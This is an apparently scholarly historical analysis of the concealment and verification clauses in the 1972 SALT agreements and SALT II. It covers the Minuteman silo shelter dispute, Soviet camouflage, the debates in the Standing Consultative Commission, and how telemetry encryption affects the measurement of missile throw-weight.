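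It was unclear what the Soviets meant by espionage. According to Perry (1977), in *The Faces of Verification*, they gave only one example during the talks, the U-2. The American delegation "did not inquire too closely", Perry writes, and nobody established whether the Soviets objected to an aircraft in their airspace or to the detail of its photographs. If the detail was the problem, a sharp enough satellite camera might also count as espionage. Harris's draft also raises the question of at what resolution observation becomes espionage. The best American satellite photographs had a resolution of about half a foot, while American intelligence put the Soviet best at three feet.

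In its letter, the State Department told Nixon that the first paragraph required no changes in "current operating practices and procedures" for national technical means, nearly the same sentence he had ordered his delegates to drop in March. But the letter was addressed to the president, not to Moscow. Sidney Graybeal, a former American commissioner on the Standing Consultative Commission, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in 1979 that presentations to Congress could help to explain an agreement but should not change its meaning. He also warned that Soviet silence did not amount to agreement. If he was right, the original plan to read out the statement while the Soviets said nothing would have achieved less than its supporters hoped.

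### Intended and unintended interference

Neither agreement defines interference. Destroying a satellite or jamming its signals would presumably qualify, but a radar beam that briefly disturbs a receiver is a harder case. The ban on concealment includes the word "deliberate", but the non-interference promise does not, so on its own it might make accidental interference a violation.

Article XIII of the ABM Treaty makes that reading unlikely. It tasks the Standing Consultative Commission with considering "questions involving unintended interference" with national technical means, and the Interim Agreement adopts the same procedure. The sensible interpretation is that intentional interference breaks the agreement, while accidental interference is a matter for private discussion. The State Department likewise described Article XII as a ban on intentional interference. The Soviet radar that illuminated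 an American listening satellite would have been a good candidate for such a discussion if the reconnaissance office had been willing to reveal what the satellite had recorded.

The commission could discuss a problem but not rule on it, and each side decided what information to provide. It could consider ambiguous situations, so a government could ask a question without alleging a violation. Article XIII did not mention unintended concealment. The State Department thought the commission could discuss concealment anyway, and the SALT II treaty of 1979 added the "unintended impeding" of verification to the matters the commission could consider.

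This protection lasted only as long as the agreements did. Either side could withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests.

### Three roofs

The concealment ban applies only to deliberate measures that impede the use of national technical means to verify compliance with the agreement's own provisions. The exemption for current practices permits some measures that the ban would otherwise cover.

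The Interim Agreement limits missile submarines, but it did not require either side to change its current "construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices". A shipyard that had assembled these submarines in a roofed hall since 1965 could therefore keep doing so, even though the roof hid them. The other side could count the submarines when they left the hall.

If the country builds a second hall in 1974, its lawyers can argue that assembling submarines under a roof was already its practice. The other government can reply, as the State Department's letter suggests, that the exemption covers only the continuation of what a country was doing in 1972. The agreements don't list each country's practices at that time, so each side would have to argue from its own old photographs.

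The exemption also covers only four kinds of work, which do not include mooring a finished submarine in port. The American delegation evidently saw a risk here, since on 20 May 1972 it stressed the importance of Article V for "fitting out or berthing submarines". This unilateral statement did not bind the Soviets.

Suppose a country puts a new roof over an ICBM silo while modernizing the silo, and says the roof is there to keep out snow. The two sides had agreed that modernization could increase a silo's dimensions by no more than 10 to 15 percent, so a roof that prevents a satellite from measuring the silo impedes verification of that limit. If "deliberate" describes the act of covering the silo, the country has broken the agreement, because it built the roof on purpose. If the word describes an intention to hide, the accuser has to prove that motive from photographs. How long the cover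 stays on also matters, since one removed after two weeks may only delay the measurement. The two governments argued over real cases of this kind later in the decade.

The Interim Agreement bans concealment only when it impedes verification of the agreement's provisions. A party may therefore put a new roof over a bomber factory, even if it admits that the purpose is to hide the bombers, because the agreement does not limit bombers. It may also cover a factory for mobile ICBMs. The United States had declared that deploying such missiles would be inconsistent with the agreement's objectives, but no provision prohibits it. Even a factory that makes missiles for existing silos may have a new roof, because the agreement limits launchers, not missiles.

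The answer changes if engineers under that roof are building a mobile radar for missile defense, which the ABM Treaty forbids. From above, the factories may look identical. The roof prevents an observer from finding out what is under it, which the observer needs to know to show that the concealment ban applies.

### A declining share of what mattered

Harris generalized this problem in a draft that the reconnaissance office helped research and released in 2025, although according to its preface the views are not the office's. Harris separates verification from warning, which means judging whether a country is becoming more dangerous. Much of what matters for warning may be legal. In Harris's judgment, the facts that the 1972 agreements protected from concealment and interference were "a declining share" of those that affected the strategic balance.

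The argument is that negotiators prefer to limit things the other side can check, and numbers are easier to check than quality. A satellite can count missile-defense sites more easily than it can show that nobody has improved an air-defense missile. As countries get better at hiding things, negotiators have more reason to settle for limits they can verify, even if other things matter more. Meanwhile, weapons improve in ways the limits do not cover. Harris's examples include more accurate warheads, better methods of finding submarines and breakthroughs in missile defense. The draft does not measure the share, so "declining" is a judgment, but it fits the Soviet move to missiles with several warheads in existing silos.

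Harris concluded that the Soviets had virtually no legal duty to leave American satellites alone while they were collecting intelligence unrelated to the agreements. This is probably right as a reading of the text, but it matters less for interference than for concealment. A satellite photographs silos and tank parks on the same pass, so a country that destroys it to protect the tanks also stops it from counting the silos, which breaks the promise not to interfere with verification. Only selective interference, such as jamming a receiver over one area for a few minutes, could exploit the gap. Concealment is selective by nature, since a country can cover its tanks and leave its silos in view without hiding anything the agreements entitled the other side to see.

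New satellites such as KENNEN, which sent pictures to the ground almost immediately, could help commanders in a battle. Some American officials also feared that using the satellites this way might forfeit the protection they had as means of verification. Harris's draft calls this argument incomplete because, in a war, Soviet leaders would care more about how much harm the satellite was doing them than about its role in verification.

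### Vague wording and precise wording

Graybeal, commissioner from 1973 to 1976, thought the negotiators had been right not to define deliberate concealment. He told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the two sides needed clear, agreed definitions of what they were limiting, but that a detailed list of forbidden ways to hide things would invite the other side to find one not on the list. General wording left the United States free to challenge methods nobody had thought of in 1972.

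His other reason was secrecy. Specifying which radio signals a missile test must not hide would have shown the Soviets which signals the Americans needed, and from that they could have worked out what American listening posts could receive. Graybeal thought Soviet uncertainty about this was one of the best deterrents to cheating.

The best evidence for his view comes from the treaty's ban on testing air-defense equipment "in an ABM mode", a phrase the treaty did not define. The United States gave examples of such tests in a unilateral statement, which also exempted radars used for safety or instrumentation on test ranges. In 1973 and 1974 American intelligence saw signs that the radar of the SA-5 air-defense missile was tracking ballistic missiles in flight. When the United States complained, the Soviets answered that the treaty did not limit range-safety or instrumentation radars, and they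 mentioned the American statement. "That one may have hurt us," Graybeal said. The tracking stopped soon afterward. The treaty's general wording had been enough to support the complaint, which the Soviets answered with the help of the detail the Americans had added.

Critics could point to the SS-19, which the Soviets deployed without breaking any provision of the Interim Agreement. The agreement forbade converting launchers for light ICBMs into launchers for heavy ones, but the Soviets would not agree on a definition of "heavy". The United States announced that it would count as heavy any missile significantly larger than the SS-11. The Soviets rejected this and deployed the larger SS-19. According to Perry, Fred Iklé, the director of the arms control agency, declared in 1976 that the United States would not settle for ambiguities and unilateral statements in future agreements. Senator John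 Glenn went further at the 1979 hearing. He wanted the Soviets either to accept the American interpretations of SALT II or to know that violating them could end the treaty.

These complaints are mostly about how limits are defined, where Graybeal agreed that precision was essential. But negotiators could not always get it. He recalled that the Americans had tried and failed to get a limit on missile volume, so in 1972 they had to choose between leaving a word undefined and having no provision at all.

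Perry's criticism bears more directly on concealment. A democracy struggles to respond to a threat while its leaders are still arguing about whether it exists. A country can exploit this by hiding things slowly and on a small scale, and a vague ban gives the leaders something else to argue about. Perry also reports an American belief that the Soviets had taken unfair advantage of the current-practices exemption, which he calls a "grandfather clause". *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, a paper by a critic of Soviet compliance, alleges a "massive" Soviet effort at camouflage and concealment since 1972.

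Graybeal's own description of the Soviets partly supports the critics. He called the "spirit of the agreement" an American invention and said that only the letter counted in Moscow. A government that honors only the letter benefits when the letter is vague. But precise wording would not have produced a verdict either. *SALT II*, a paper on verification of the 1979 treaty, notes that there was "no impartial judge" with compulsory jurisdiction over the two countries. Whether vague or precise, the clauses depended on one side complaining early and the other caring enough about the agreement to respond.

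Graybeal's reasons for leaving phrases undefined are strong for "deliberate concealment" but weak for "current practices". Each side could have declared its own covered halls and working methods in 1972 without revealing anything about the other's sensors. Such a list would have settled in advance whether a hall built in 1974 was new. The obstacle was probably the Soviet Union's secrecy about its own weapons. The Soviet government hid such facts from its own negotiators, so it was unlikely to list them for the Americans.

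### Whether the clauses made satellite reconnaissance lawful

There is a strong case that satellite photography was lawful between the two parties. Each had agreed that it "shall use" its national technical means to check compliance, and without inspectors only a satellite could count silos deep inside the Soviet Union. If satellite photography were unlawful, that commitment would mean almost nothing. At least one Soviet specialist, G. A. Trofimenko, publicly acknowledged the role of satellites, writing in the journal of Moscow's USA Institute in September 1974 that verification by national means would be done "primarily by satellite".

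Harris's draft rejects this conclusion. It argues that the Soviets had never given up the legal case they made in 1960, when the jurist G. Zhukov cited the Chicago Convention on civil aviation to deny that satellite espionage was lawful. Every later text they accepted, including the 1972 agreements, required conduct in accordance with international law, which left room for the old argument. The draft gives a lot of weight to old articles and little to the Soviets' own satellite espionage. It is more convincing as a warning that Moscow might someday call one satellite, or one use of it, espionage while still accepting the rest.

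The clauses did not bind other countries, since a treaty between two countries does not bind a third. They could still have contributed to a general rule through custom, which arises when states follow a practice consistently and accept it as law. Supporters of such a rule could argue that by the mid-1970s both countries' satellites had operated unimpeded for about 14 years, and that the 1972 agreements showed the two leading space powers accepting the practice. Harris argues in the draft that the Soviets had tolerated satellites without ever agreeing that spying from space was legal. The Soviets' refusal in February 1972 to let the American statement go unanswered supports this view.

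Later writers see some wider significance in the clauses. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security* treats the ABM Treaty as one of several agreements that supplemented the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 by distinguishing stabilizing uses of space from destabilizing ones. Bourbonniere (2005) reports a stronger claim by the space lawyer Nandasiri Jasentuliyana, that agreements protecting national technical means had narrowed the right of self-defense, so a state could not justify attacking a protected military satellite as self-defense under the United Nations Charter. That is plausible between the parties to such an agreement, but it is hard to see how two governments could reduce a third country's Charter rights by signing a treaty with each other.

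State practice supports a right to observe other countries from orbit fairly well, because many countries have been photographed this way for decades and have mostly tolerated it. A right to observe without interference depends much more on treaties. Michael Krepon, an arms control analyst writing during the Senate's debate over the New START treaty of 2010, warned that each agreement that lapsed removed a binding obligation to leave monitoring satellites alone. Few people have even suggested that custom forbids concealment, so a country that has signed no such agreement may have to tolerate a foreign satellite overhead but can still hide whatever it likes under a roof.

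## Covered silos and camouflage, 1973–1979

The Soviet Union made the first complaint about concealment under the 1972 agreements. In 1973 its diplomats objected to the temporary shelters that American crews put over the silos of Minuteman missiles, the main American ICBMs, while working on the silos. By early 1975 the United States had its own complaints about nets and covers at Soviet test ranges and shipyards. Both governments eventually removed some covers, but neither agreed that it had broken the concealment ban.

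### Shelters over Minuteman silos

American crews had worked under shelters since 1962. The early shelters covered either 300 or 700 square feet, but in 1973 the crews began to use prefabricated ones of about 2,700 square feet. The State Department published these figures in a July 1979 compliance report, which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee reprinted that fall. Four to twelve of the new shelters stood at any one time, and each stayed over its silo for ten days to four weeks, depending on the weather.

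The Americans said the shelters were there to keep out the weather. According to a Defense Department paper handled by the White House aide Connor (1976, *SALT Compliance*), the United States was reinforcing its silos against nuclear attack, and the crews needed suitable conditions for curing and bonding concrete and for some of the welding.

This defense depended on "deliberate" referring to motive. American officials could also have cited the current-practices exemption, since their crews had used shelters for ten years before the signing. But the exemption applied more clearly to the small shelters than to the large ones, which the State Department dated to 1973, after the signing. The Defense Department wrote that eight shelters of a new design came into use from 1972. According to both departments, the Americans instead defended the shelters by citing their purpose.

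The Soviets argued that the shelters had to be removed immediately because satellites could not see through them, and their effect was therefore to conceal activity from national technical means.

The United States probably could not have cheated on a large scale by covering silos. At most twelve silos were under large shelters at once, about one percent of the 1,054 ICBM launchers the Interim Agreement allowed it. The shelters delayed any measurement of a silo's size by only a few weeks. But they could permanently hide work inside a silo, because nobody could inspect it from above after the crew had closed the lid.

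Some senior Americans privately thought the Soviet complaint had some merit. When the National Security Council (1975) met on 5 March to prepare for Senate hearings on compliance, Kissinger, by then secretary of state, said that the covers made him uneasy and that "all hell would break loose" if the Soviets did the same. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had complained about the shelters to President Gerald Ford at their summit in Vladivostok the previous November.

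General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had brought a photograph of what amounted to a building in which contractors worked. Brown said that the military had always used such shelters, though "they do get bigger as we go along". For about $750,000, contractors could modify them so that the roofs came off in daylight and good weather, which would leave each silo open to view for about twelve hours a day. Fred Iklé, the director of the arms control agency, thought the program could do without the shelters. William Clements, the deputy secretary of defense, wanted to offer the Soviets on-site inspection, but Kissinger preferred to save that for something more important.

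For almost two years the United States did none of this. Then in early 1977 it cut the size of the shelters by almost half, after the two governments had explicitly confirmed a shared view that neither should put shelters that impeded verification over ICBM silos. The smaller shelters still covered about twice as much ground as the largest of the 1960s. The Soviets said that they still impeded verification. The Americans replied that they had always complied with the agreement and had no need to do more.

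In November 1978 the Soviets raised the issue again, with a better argument. The SALT II treaty, then under negotiation, would set a separate limit on launchers for missiles with several warheads. The limit would cover Minuteman III but not Minuteman II, and the Soviets said they had trouble telling their launchers apart. The shelters made this harder. In March 1975 Kissinger had taken the Soviet position in the talks as a sign that Moscow would not press this distinction.

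The new limit made the same shelter a more serious obstacle to verification. Under the Interim Agreement, a silo counted as one launcher whatever crews did inside it, but under SALT II it would matter which missile the silo was equipped for. A crew could change that during the weeks when a shelter hid the silo from satellites. The Americans repeated that the shelters were only for protection from the weather, but offered to stop using them. They did so in May 1979, a month before SALT II was signed and about six years after the first Soviet complaint.

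Sidney Graybeal, who had answered Soviet complaints as American commissioner, listed five of them for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. He considered the shelters "the only real and legitimate Soviet concern" among them.

### Nets, hull covers and a rubber submarine

American analysts had seen the Soviets conceal weapons work since the 1960s, and in 1974 they saw much more concealment. The new concealment did not stop the United States from checking compliance with the 1972 agreements, but officials worried about what would happen if it kept growing. They decided to raise the issue at a special session of the Standing Consultative Commission, held from 28 January to 13 February 1975.

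The Defense Department paper that Connor handled lists the three examples the Americans gave. The Soviets had concealed activity at missile test ranges, apparently during flight tests of a new mobile ICBM. They had also covered equipment at a test range for missile defenses and hull sections of missile submarines under construction. The Americans proposed that all of this stop.

The Soviets denied that any of the three examples violated a provision or that their concealment was expanding. They said they were building submarines as they always had, and that American shipyards also used covers extensively. They were right about the shipyards. Kissinger told his colleagues in March, "We build our submarines in sheds, also."

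At that March meeting of the National Security Council, William Colby, the director of central intelligence, and his colleague Carl Duckett went through the photographs. Ford asked whether a cover at a missile test center was itself a violation. Colby said it was not, because the Soviets had never agreed not to develop mobile missiles. Kissinger added that they had not agreed to put their test range under controls either. Duckett pointed out that nets like these had been in place before SALT I, so the Soviets could argue they were not changing their practices.

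Another photograph showed a revetment, a protective bank or wall, that the Soviets had covered with a net and later uncovered. Ford asked what had been underneath. Duckett answered that it was just a revetment, because whatever had been there was movable. Removing the net therefore did not reveal what had been there while it was in place.

Colby then brought up a Soviet dummy submarine made of rubber. Analysts had seen one with a bend in it, which Colby joked was "designed to go around curves". The Soviets had earlier built wooden dummies, which were later found broken on the shore. The officials did not know what the dummies were for. Colby suggested that they were decoys meant to fool bombers. Duckett thought the Soviets might be keeping a real submarine inside a construction shed and a dummy outside. James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense, called it a shell game. Kissinger said he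 did not know what the practice violated.

A dummy submarine may deceive a bomber, but by itself it is a poor way to deceive a treaty monitor. Under a ceiling on submarines, a dummy that passes for a real one counts toward the limit. It helps a cheater only if it takes the place of a real submarine whose absence analysts would otherwise notice. None of the officials said they had evidence of such a substitution.

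Schlesinger concluded that the concealment violated the spirit of the agreement. Ford concluded that the United States needed to get as good as possible at detecting it. In April, analysts found that the Soviets had stopped some of the earlier practices and that concealment no longer seemed to be expanding. The American commissioner closed the discussion for the time being and said the United States would not reopen it if Soviet conduct stayed within the agreements.

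Early in 1977 American satellites found a large net over an ICBM test silo that the Soviets were converting. The United States raised the issue in the SALT II talks, where the two sides were already discussing deliberate concealment. In a compliance report that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee reprinted, the State Department explained that the net was a concern because both sides had promised not to enlarge their silos significantly, and nobody could measure a silo through a net.

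Moscow answered that the Interim Agreement did not apply to this activity, and later removed the net. Its legal position was arguable, because separate rules limited the number and purpose of test launchers, and whether the limit on silo dimensions also covered a test silo was open to dispute. The American position was awkward too, because in the same months American crews were working under shelters over operational silos, to which the limit on dimensions plainly applied. Washington judged these shelters by their purpose, although it had judged the Soviet net by what it hid.

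### What a photograph of a cover can prove

A satellite photograph can show that a cover exists, how large it is and how long it stays up, but not why it was put there. A shelter that protects wet concrete looks the same from orbit whether or not the people who ordered it also wanted to annoy Soviet photo-interpreters. The same is true of a shipyard hall. Because the ban covered "deliberate" concealment, monitors had to judge motive, which their instruments could not record.

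Analysts can work out what a construction site is for by watching it over time, provided it is left uncovered. In 1973 the United States found the Soviets building new silos of an unfamiliar design, which would have been illegal if they were for missiles. The Soviets said they were underground launch-control posts. American officials kept asking about them, and analysts kept photographing the sites as work continued. At the March 1975 meeting, Brown remarked that the Soviets had put in tunnels, underground buildings and costly electronics, which would be an expensive way to disguise cheating. By early 1977 the United States had accepted the Soviet explanation. If nets had covered the sites from the start, analysts would have had little evidence beyond that explanation.

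Other evidence could have helped with the American shelters, since the United States published so much about its weapons. But Robert Buchheim, Graybeal's successor as commissioner, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the Soviets would never admit that the treaties "provide for verification by means of looking at Time magazine". He was discussing a different Soviet complaint, about abandoned American silos, one of which was by then used to store pesticides. The Soviets insisted, with good reason, that a fact be checkable by national technical means, even if they could have learned it by driving past the site. If public information had counted as verification, the United States would have met its obligations by publishing its budget, and the Soviet Union, a closed society, would have come under pressure to do the same.

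Complaining could also give the Soviets information about American intelligence. A protest about a cover at a particular test range would reveal that a satellite had photographed the range, roughly when, and that the cover had worked. A complaint about a large net revealed little, since the Soviets must have assumed that the Americans could see it. It would have revealed more if the Americans had said what they thought was underneath and how they knew. Graybeal warned the senators against letting the Soviets use the commission to find out how well American intelligence was doing, and a senior intelligence officer sat with the American delegation to prevent this. Graybeal knew of no case in which the need to protect sources had kept the United States from complaining.

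So a government that saw a suspicious cover had an incentive to ask for its removal and say little else. It could make the request without proving what the cover was hiding. The other side could remove the cover without explaining it, and might already have moved whatever had been underneath.

### Two official judgments

In its 1979 report, the State Department treated both disputes as closed. It said that the United States had always complied with the concealment ban and that no Soviet concealment had prevented verification. Buchheim went a little further in a written answer to Senator Charles Percy, which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee printed. He wrote that in every case the United States had raised, either the Soviets had stopped the practice or new information had removed the concern, and that none of the practices had affected the strategic balance.

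In its *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States* (October 1979), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence credited "vigorous pursuit" of the issue in the commission with halting the expansion of Soviet concealment. But it expected the Soviets to continue "nearly all" of their existing concealment and deception practices, and perhaps to try new ones.

The two judgments are compatible. Buchheim's answer means that concealment had stopped growing, though it is easy to misread as saying that concealment had ended. The United States had asked the Soviets to end three named practices, but the Defense Department recorded only that "some earlier practices had ceased". Officials accepted less than they had asked for, presumably because the remaining concealment did not prevent them from counting launchers.

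The committee's claim that American pressure halted the expansion is plausible but hard to prove. The Soviets heard the complaint in late January or February 1975, and by April the analysts had seen a change. That is quick for a large military bureaucracy, though Graybeal and Buchheim both thought compliance questions reached the top of the Soviet leadership very fast. Part of the concealment concerned the flight tests of one missile and might have ended when the tests did. The committee had studied the commission's classified proceedings, so it may have had better evidence than it published.

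The committee had a stronger argument about what would happen without a treaty. SALT II permitted measures short of deliberate concealment that could still impede monitoring, but without it the Soviets would be free to conceal whatever they liked. On balance, the committee judged that the treaty would improve the American ability to monitor the forces it limited. It thought the United States could check most of the numerical limits with high or fairly high confidence under existing Soviet practices. It expected limits on the quality of weapons to be harder to check, and thought changes in Soviet practice could make them harder still.

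### The critics' evidence

Some critics outside the administration saw a campaign of deception in what officials considered a series of ambiguities. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) made this case carefully. It described canvas covers and planking over large parts of the yards where the Soviets built and refitted missile submarines, at Severomorsk on the Kola Peninsula, and similar camouflage at Khabarovsk in Siberia. Moscow said this had been standard practice since before 1972. Heritage replied that, if so, the current-practices sentence "virtually invites circumvention", and that the Soviets had made the treaty's verification provisions almost worthless without directly violating them.

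Heritage also questioned a weak point in the official account, asking whether the lack of an "expanding pattern" meant that some concealment was continuing. The Senate committee's findings suggest that it was. But Heritage conceded that violations might not have occurred or might be impossible to prove. It proposed that the side putting up a cover should have to show that it was hiding only permitted work.

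That proposal has some appeal, because the country that owns a roof knows what is under it. Under the 1972 agreements, however, that country had few ways to prove what was there without removing the roof or letting inspectors in. The rule would also have worked against the United States, which had offered only its word that its Minuteman shelters were there because of the weather.

Others made much larger claims. David Sullivan, a former CIA analyst, charged in *Strategic Review* that the Soviets had deceived Nixon and Kissinger during the SALT I talks. According to Middleton's *Deception Alleged in First Arms Talks* (1979), the alleged deception led the Americans to overlook loopholes that let the Soviets camouflage an expansion of their nuclear forces. By November Sullivan was warning of a concealment and camouflage program involving "all their strategic forces" (Soviet Aerospace, *Former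 CIA Analyst Warns of Soviet SALT II Deception*, 1979). He was then an assistant to Senator Gordon Humphrey of New Hampshire, whose *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification* alleges a "massive" Soviet camouflage effort since 1972. Their charges should therefore not count as independent confirmation of each other.

The charge of deception in the negotiations has some merit. Kissinger told the March 1975 meeting that Brezhnev had indignantly denied, several times, that the Soviets were making their silos bigger. Brezhnev had ruled out every method except the one they later used, digging deeper. But American intelligence detected the deeper silos, and the increase stayed within the agreed limit. Misleading the other side about plans during negotiations is different from hiding silos, and evidence of one is weak evidence of the other.

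Humphrey gave less evidence of physical concealment than the word "massive" suggests. His main example of Soviet conduct under SALT I, the SS-19 missile, was not hidden. He argued that American intelligence had undercounted Soviet ICBMs and submarine missiles, but he attributed this mostly to bad analysis rather than camouflage. His clearest example of a cover came from 1980 press reports that a canvas tarpaulin lay over part of a huge submarine the Soviets had just launched. He thought the tarpaulin might hide the missile launchers and that it arguably violated SALT II, which the Senate had not ratified.

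In one known case, in 1975, American intelligence undercounted Soviet submarine launchers. It expected the Soviets to report that they were 6 launchers above 740, the threshold past which they had to retire older missiles, but they reported being 23 above it. Raymond McCrory of the CIA told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that analysts then confirmed the Soviet figure. The analysts had known that one more submarine might have gone out on sea trials. The error was in the direction that worried Humphrey, but the Soviets corrected it themselves by declaring the higher number, which a government running a massive deception about its submarines would have had little reason to do.

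Humphrey's strongest point was a congressional committee's finding that U.S. officials had kept information about possible Soviet violations from analysts and policymakers. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt had written that this happened at Kissinger's direction in six cases, each time for more than two months and once for almost six months. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence agreed that in some cases officials who needed such intelligence had not received it for a time. This is a reason to trust the official reassurances less, but it does not show that the Soviets were hiding more than the government admitted.

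Everard's *Arms Control Discourse* quotes the reconnaissance expert Amrom Katz: "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." When the State Department wrote that no Soviet concealment had prevented verification, it could only be referring to concealment it knew about. Katz's remark is a fair warning against reading that statement as proof of Soviet honesty, but it doesn't prove Soviet cheating either, since it would be just as true if the Soviets had hidden nothing.

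Graybeal told the senators that cheating would delay a Soviet weapons program, cost money and probably make the weapon less reliable, because engineers could not test it in the best way. He added that the risk of being caught was "always greater than zero". These problems grow with the scale of the cheating. On the published evidence, it is quite possible that the Soviets hid a few missiles under nets. A hidden force large enough to change the strategic balance is much less likely, because they would have had to build, test, move and maintain it for years without ever leaving it uncovered when it could be seen.

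The government's secrecy also helped the critics. The commission's proceedings were private, and the Soviets objected when Washington released a compliance paper in February 1978. Senator Edmund Muskie complained at the 1979 hearing that the public was more likely to believe a specific charge that got no specific answer than a general assurance that all was well. The Defense Department had reached a similar view by January 1976. It admitted in the paper that Connor handled that sharing the facts with only a few people may have fed rumors and been "somewhat self-defeating". Ford wrote on the paper that it "may answer responsible critics".

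### Why nobody admitted a breach

The Soviets could admit a violation when the rule was clear enough. Procedures agreed in 1974 gave each side four months to dismantle any launcher it replaced. In early 1976 the Soviets fell behind on 41 launchers and said so before the Americans could complain. Howard Stoertz, a senior intelligence officer, thought that this had been difficult for them and that only the highest leadership could have authorized it. But the deadline was specific and the launchers were in plain view, so the Soviets had no grounds to dispute the violation.

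The concealment ban contained no such number. A government accused of breaking it could always claim a different purpose, cite an old practice or argue that the agreement did not cover the site. Conceding would also have set a precedent. If the Americans had admitted that a weather shelter was deliberate concealment, the Soviets could have applied the same interpretation to the roofs of American shipyards. The Soviets would have invited questions about everything else at their test ranges if they had accepted that the ban applied to the netted test silo.

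Removing a cover, by contrast, was cheap. Brown's removable roofs would have cost less than a million dollars, and a net costs far less. The owner gave up some convenience or secrecy but kept its legal position. The side that had complained got to see the silo, which was what it needed for verification, and did not need the owner to admit a violation.

Privacy and reciprocity made this easier. Buchheim told the senators that the Soviets would tolerate almost any language in the commission, including the word "cheating", but reacted badly to public accusations. They also wanted the two sides' records to look balanced, so if Soviet conduct took up too much of the agenda, they would find some American conduct to discuss. The Minuteman shelters were a real grievance, but they also served this purpose. Giving up the shelters made it easier for the Americans to object to Soviet nets.

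The arrangement worked slowly. The United States kept using large shelters for about four years after the first Soviet complaint, and smaller ones for two years after that. The delay was tolerable because the shelters probably hid nothing forbidden and each came off within weeks. If they had hidden important work, six years would have been more than enough time to finish it.

The two governments settled the question of covered silos in a common understanding attached to SALT II, agreeing not to use shelters over ICBM silo launchers if the shelters impeded verification by national technical means. The new rule did not include the word "deliberate", so a country could no longer defend such a shelter by saying that it protected the silo from the weather.

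## Encrypted signals from missile tests

Neither government lost much by giving up shelters over silos. Telemetry was harder to settle. Telemetry is the radio signals that carry measurements of a missile's performance to the ground during a test flight, and in the 1970s the Soviet Union encoded some of it. American radars could still track the missile, but American analysts could not read the encoded measurements.

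### What a missile reports about itself

A test missile carries instruments that measure fuel flow, acceleration and many other things, and a transmitter that sends the readings to the ground on many channels at once. The engineers need this broadcast because the flight usually destroys the missile. A foreign government that picks up the broadcast can also learn a great deal, if it can work out what the numbers mean.

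A country monitoring these signals can learn, among other things, a missile's throw-weight, which is hard to judge from outside. The SALT II treaty defined throw-weight as the combined weight of a missile's reentry vehicles (the casings that carry the warheads back through the atmosphere), the device that aims and releases them, and any decoys or other aids for getting past missile defenses. The 1979 verification paper *SALT II* mentions fuel-flow readings as one way to calculate throw-weight.

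The calculation rests on Newton's second law. An engine's thrust is roughly the mass of propellant it burns each second multiplied by the speed of the exhaust. Dividing thrust by acceleration gives the mass that the engine is pushing:

mass = (propellant burned per second × exhaust speed) ÷ acceleration.

If a stage burns 100 kilograms of fuel a second, its exhaust leaves at 3,000 meters per second, and the missile's accelerometer reads 30 meters per second squared, the missile's mass at that moment is 100 × 3,000 ÷ 30, or 10,000 kilograms. At lift-off, this calculation gives the launch-weight. When the last stage burns out, it gives the throw-weight plus the weight of the empty stage. Radar can measure a missile's motion from a distance, but it can't measure fuel flow.

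Other readings show when each stage drops away and how the front section of a missile with several warheads maneuvers to aim each one. Analysts also hoped to learn how the guidance worked, how accurate it was and what problems the developers were having, according to *Telemetry Intelligence (TELINT) During the Cold War* (Bernard, 2016), a history published by the National Security Agency, the US agency that intercepts foreign signals.

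Intercepted telemetry doesn't come with labels identifying each reading. Bernard explains that analysts first had to establish that a signal was telemetry from a particular test, then match each channel to what it measured. For example, a reading that fell to zero just as radar showed a stage dropping away probably came from that stage's engine. An agency engineer quoted in The Space Review's *Stealing secrets from the ether* called the raw data "noisy, degraded, incomplete, and imperfectly instrumented".

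### Listening, and ways to prevent it

A receiver generally needs a clear line of sight to a missile to pick up its signals. The CIA ran listening posts in northern Iran from the late 1950s. One that opened in 1964 was much closer to the Soviet launch site at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan than other American stations were. Receivers on Shemya Island in Alaska, along with ships and aircraft, covered the end of the flight, where reentry vehicles came down on the Kamchatka Peninsula or in the Pacific.

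These posts depended on the governments that hosted them. The United States had left its site in Pakistan by 1970, and its operations in Turkey stopped for three years from 1975. The Iranian revolution closed the posts in Iran in 1979, the year SALT II was signed, and American intelligence had to review how well it could monitor the treaty without them. Satellites were less exposed to politics. The first telemetry satellites flew in low orbits, so they spent little time over their targets, but the later RHYOLITE series flew high enough to intercept signals almost continuously, even from a missile still on its launch pad.

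A government that wants to keep its readings private can encrypt the broadcast so only someone with the key can read them. It can also record the readings on board and retrieve the tape after the flight, or transmit a signal strong enough for its own receivers but too weak for a distant satellite to pick up. Encryption is probably the most convenient, because the engineers still get their data immediately, even if the missile blows up.

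### Coded tests under the Interim Agreement

The Interim Agreement banned concealment only where it impeded verification of the agreement's limits on launchers, and an analyst can count silos without knowing how much the missiles inside them weigh. In a July 1979 compliance report that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee reprinted, the State Department accepted that encoding telemetry would be inconsistent with the agreement if it impeded verification, but said the US government had not considered the encoding to be an impediment.

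Encrypted signals from Soviet missile tests still bothered American officials. According to a press report, *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass*, they raised the subject in the Standing Consultative Commission. The State Department's account lists encryption only among charges made in the press. The Americans had the beginnings of an argument against it, since telemetry helps to establish how heavy a missile is and the agreement restricted launchers for heavy ICBMs. But the two sides had not agreed on a definition of "heavy", so there was no agreed threshold that encryption could prevent the Americans from checking.

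### What SALT II changed

SALT II set the missing numerical limits. It classed an ICBM as heavy if its launch-weight or throw-weight exceeded that of the heaviest light ICBM either side had deployed when the treaty was signed. Each side could test and deploy only one new type of light ICBM, and a missile counted as a new type if it differed from existing ones by more than 5 percent in length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight. No ICBM could carry more than ten reentry vehicles, and most existing types had lower limits. The treaty also limited the number of maneuvers a missile could make in a test to aim and release warheads, and a maneuver counted even if the missile released no warhead.

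Limits like these require precise measurement. Suppose an old missile has a throw-weight of 1,000 kilograms and its successor has one of 1,080, which makes the successor a new type. With good telemetry, analysts might place the successor's throw-weight between 1,060 and 1,100 kilograms and be confident of a breach. If encryption hides the fuel flow and they can only place the throw-weight between 950 and 1,210, they can't tell whether the missile is legal. Even with the existing sensors, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence thought that the United States could monitor some of the treaty's provisions only with low confidence.

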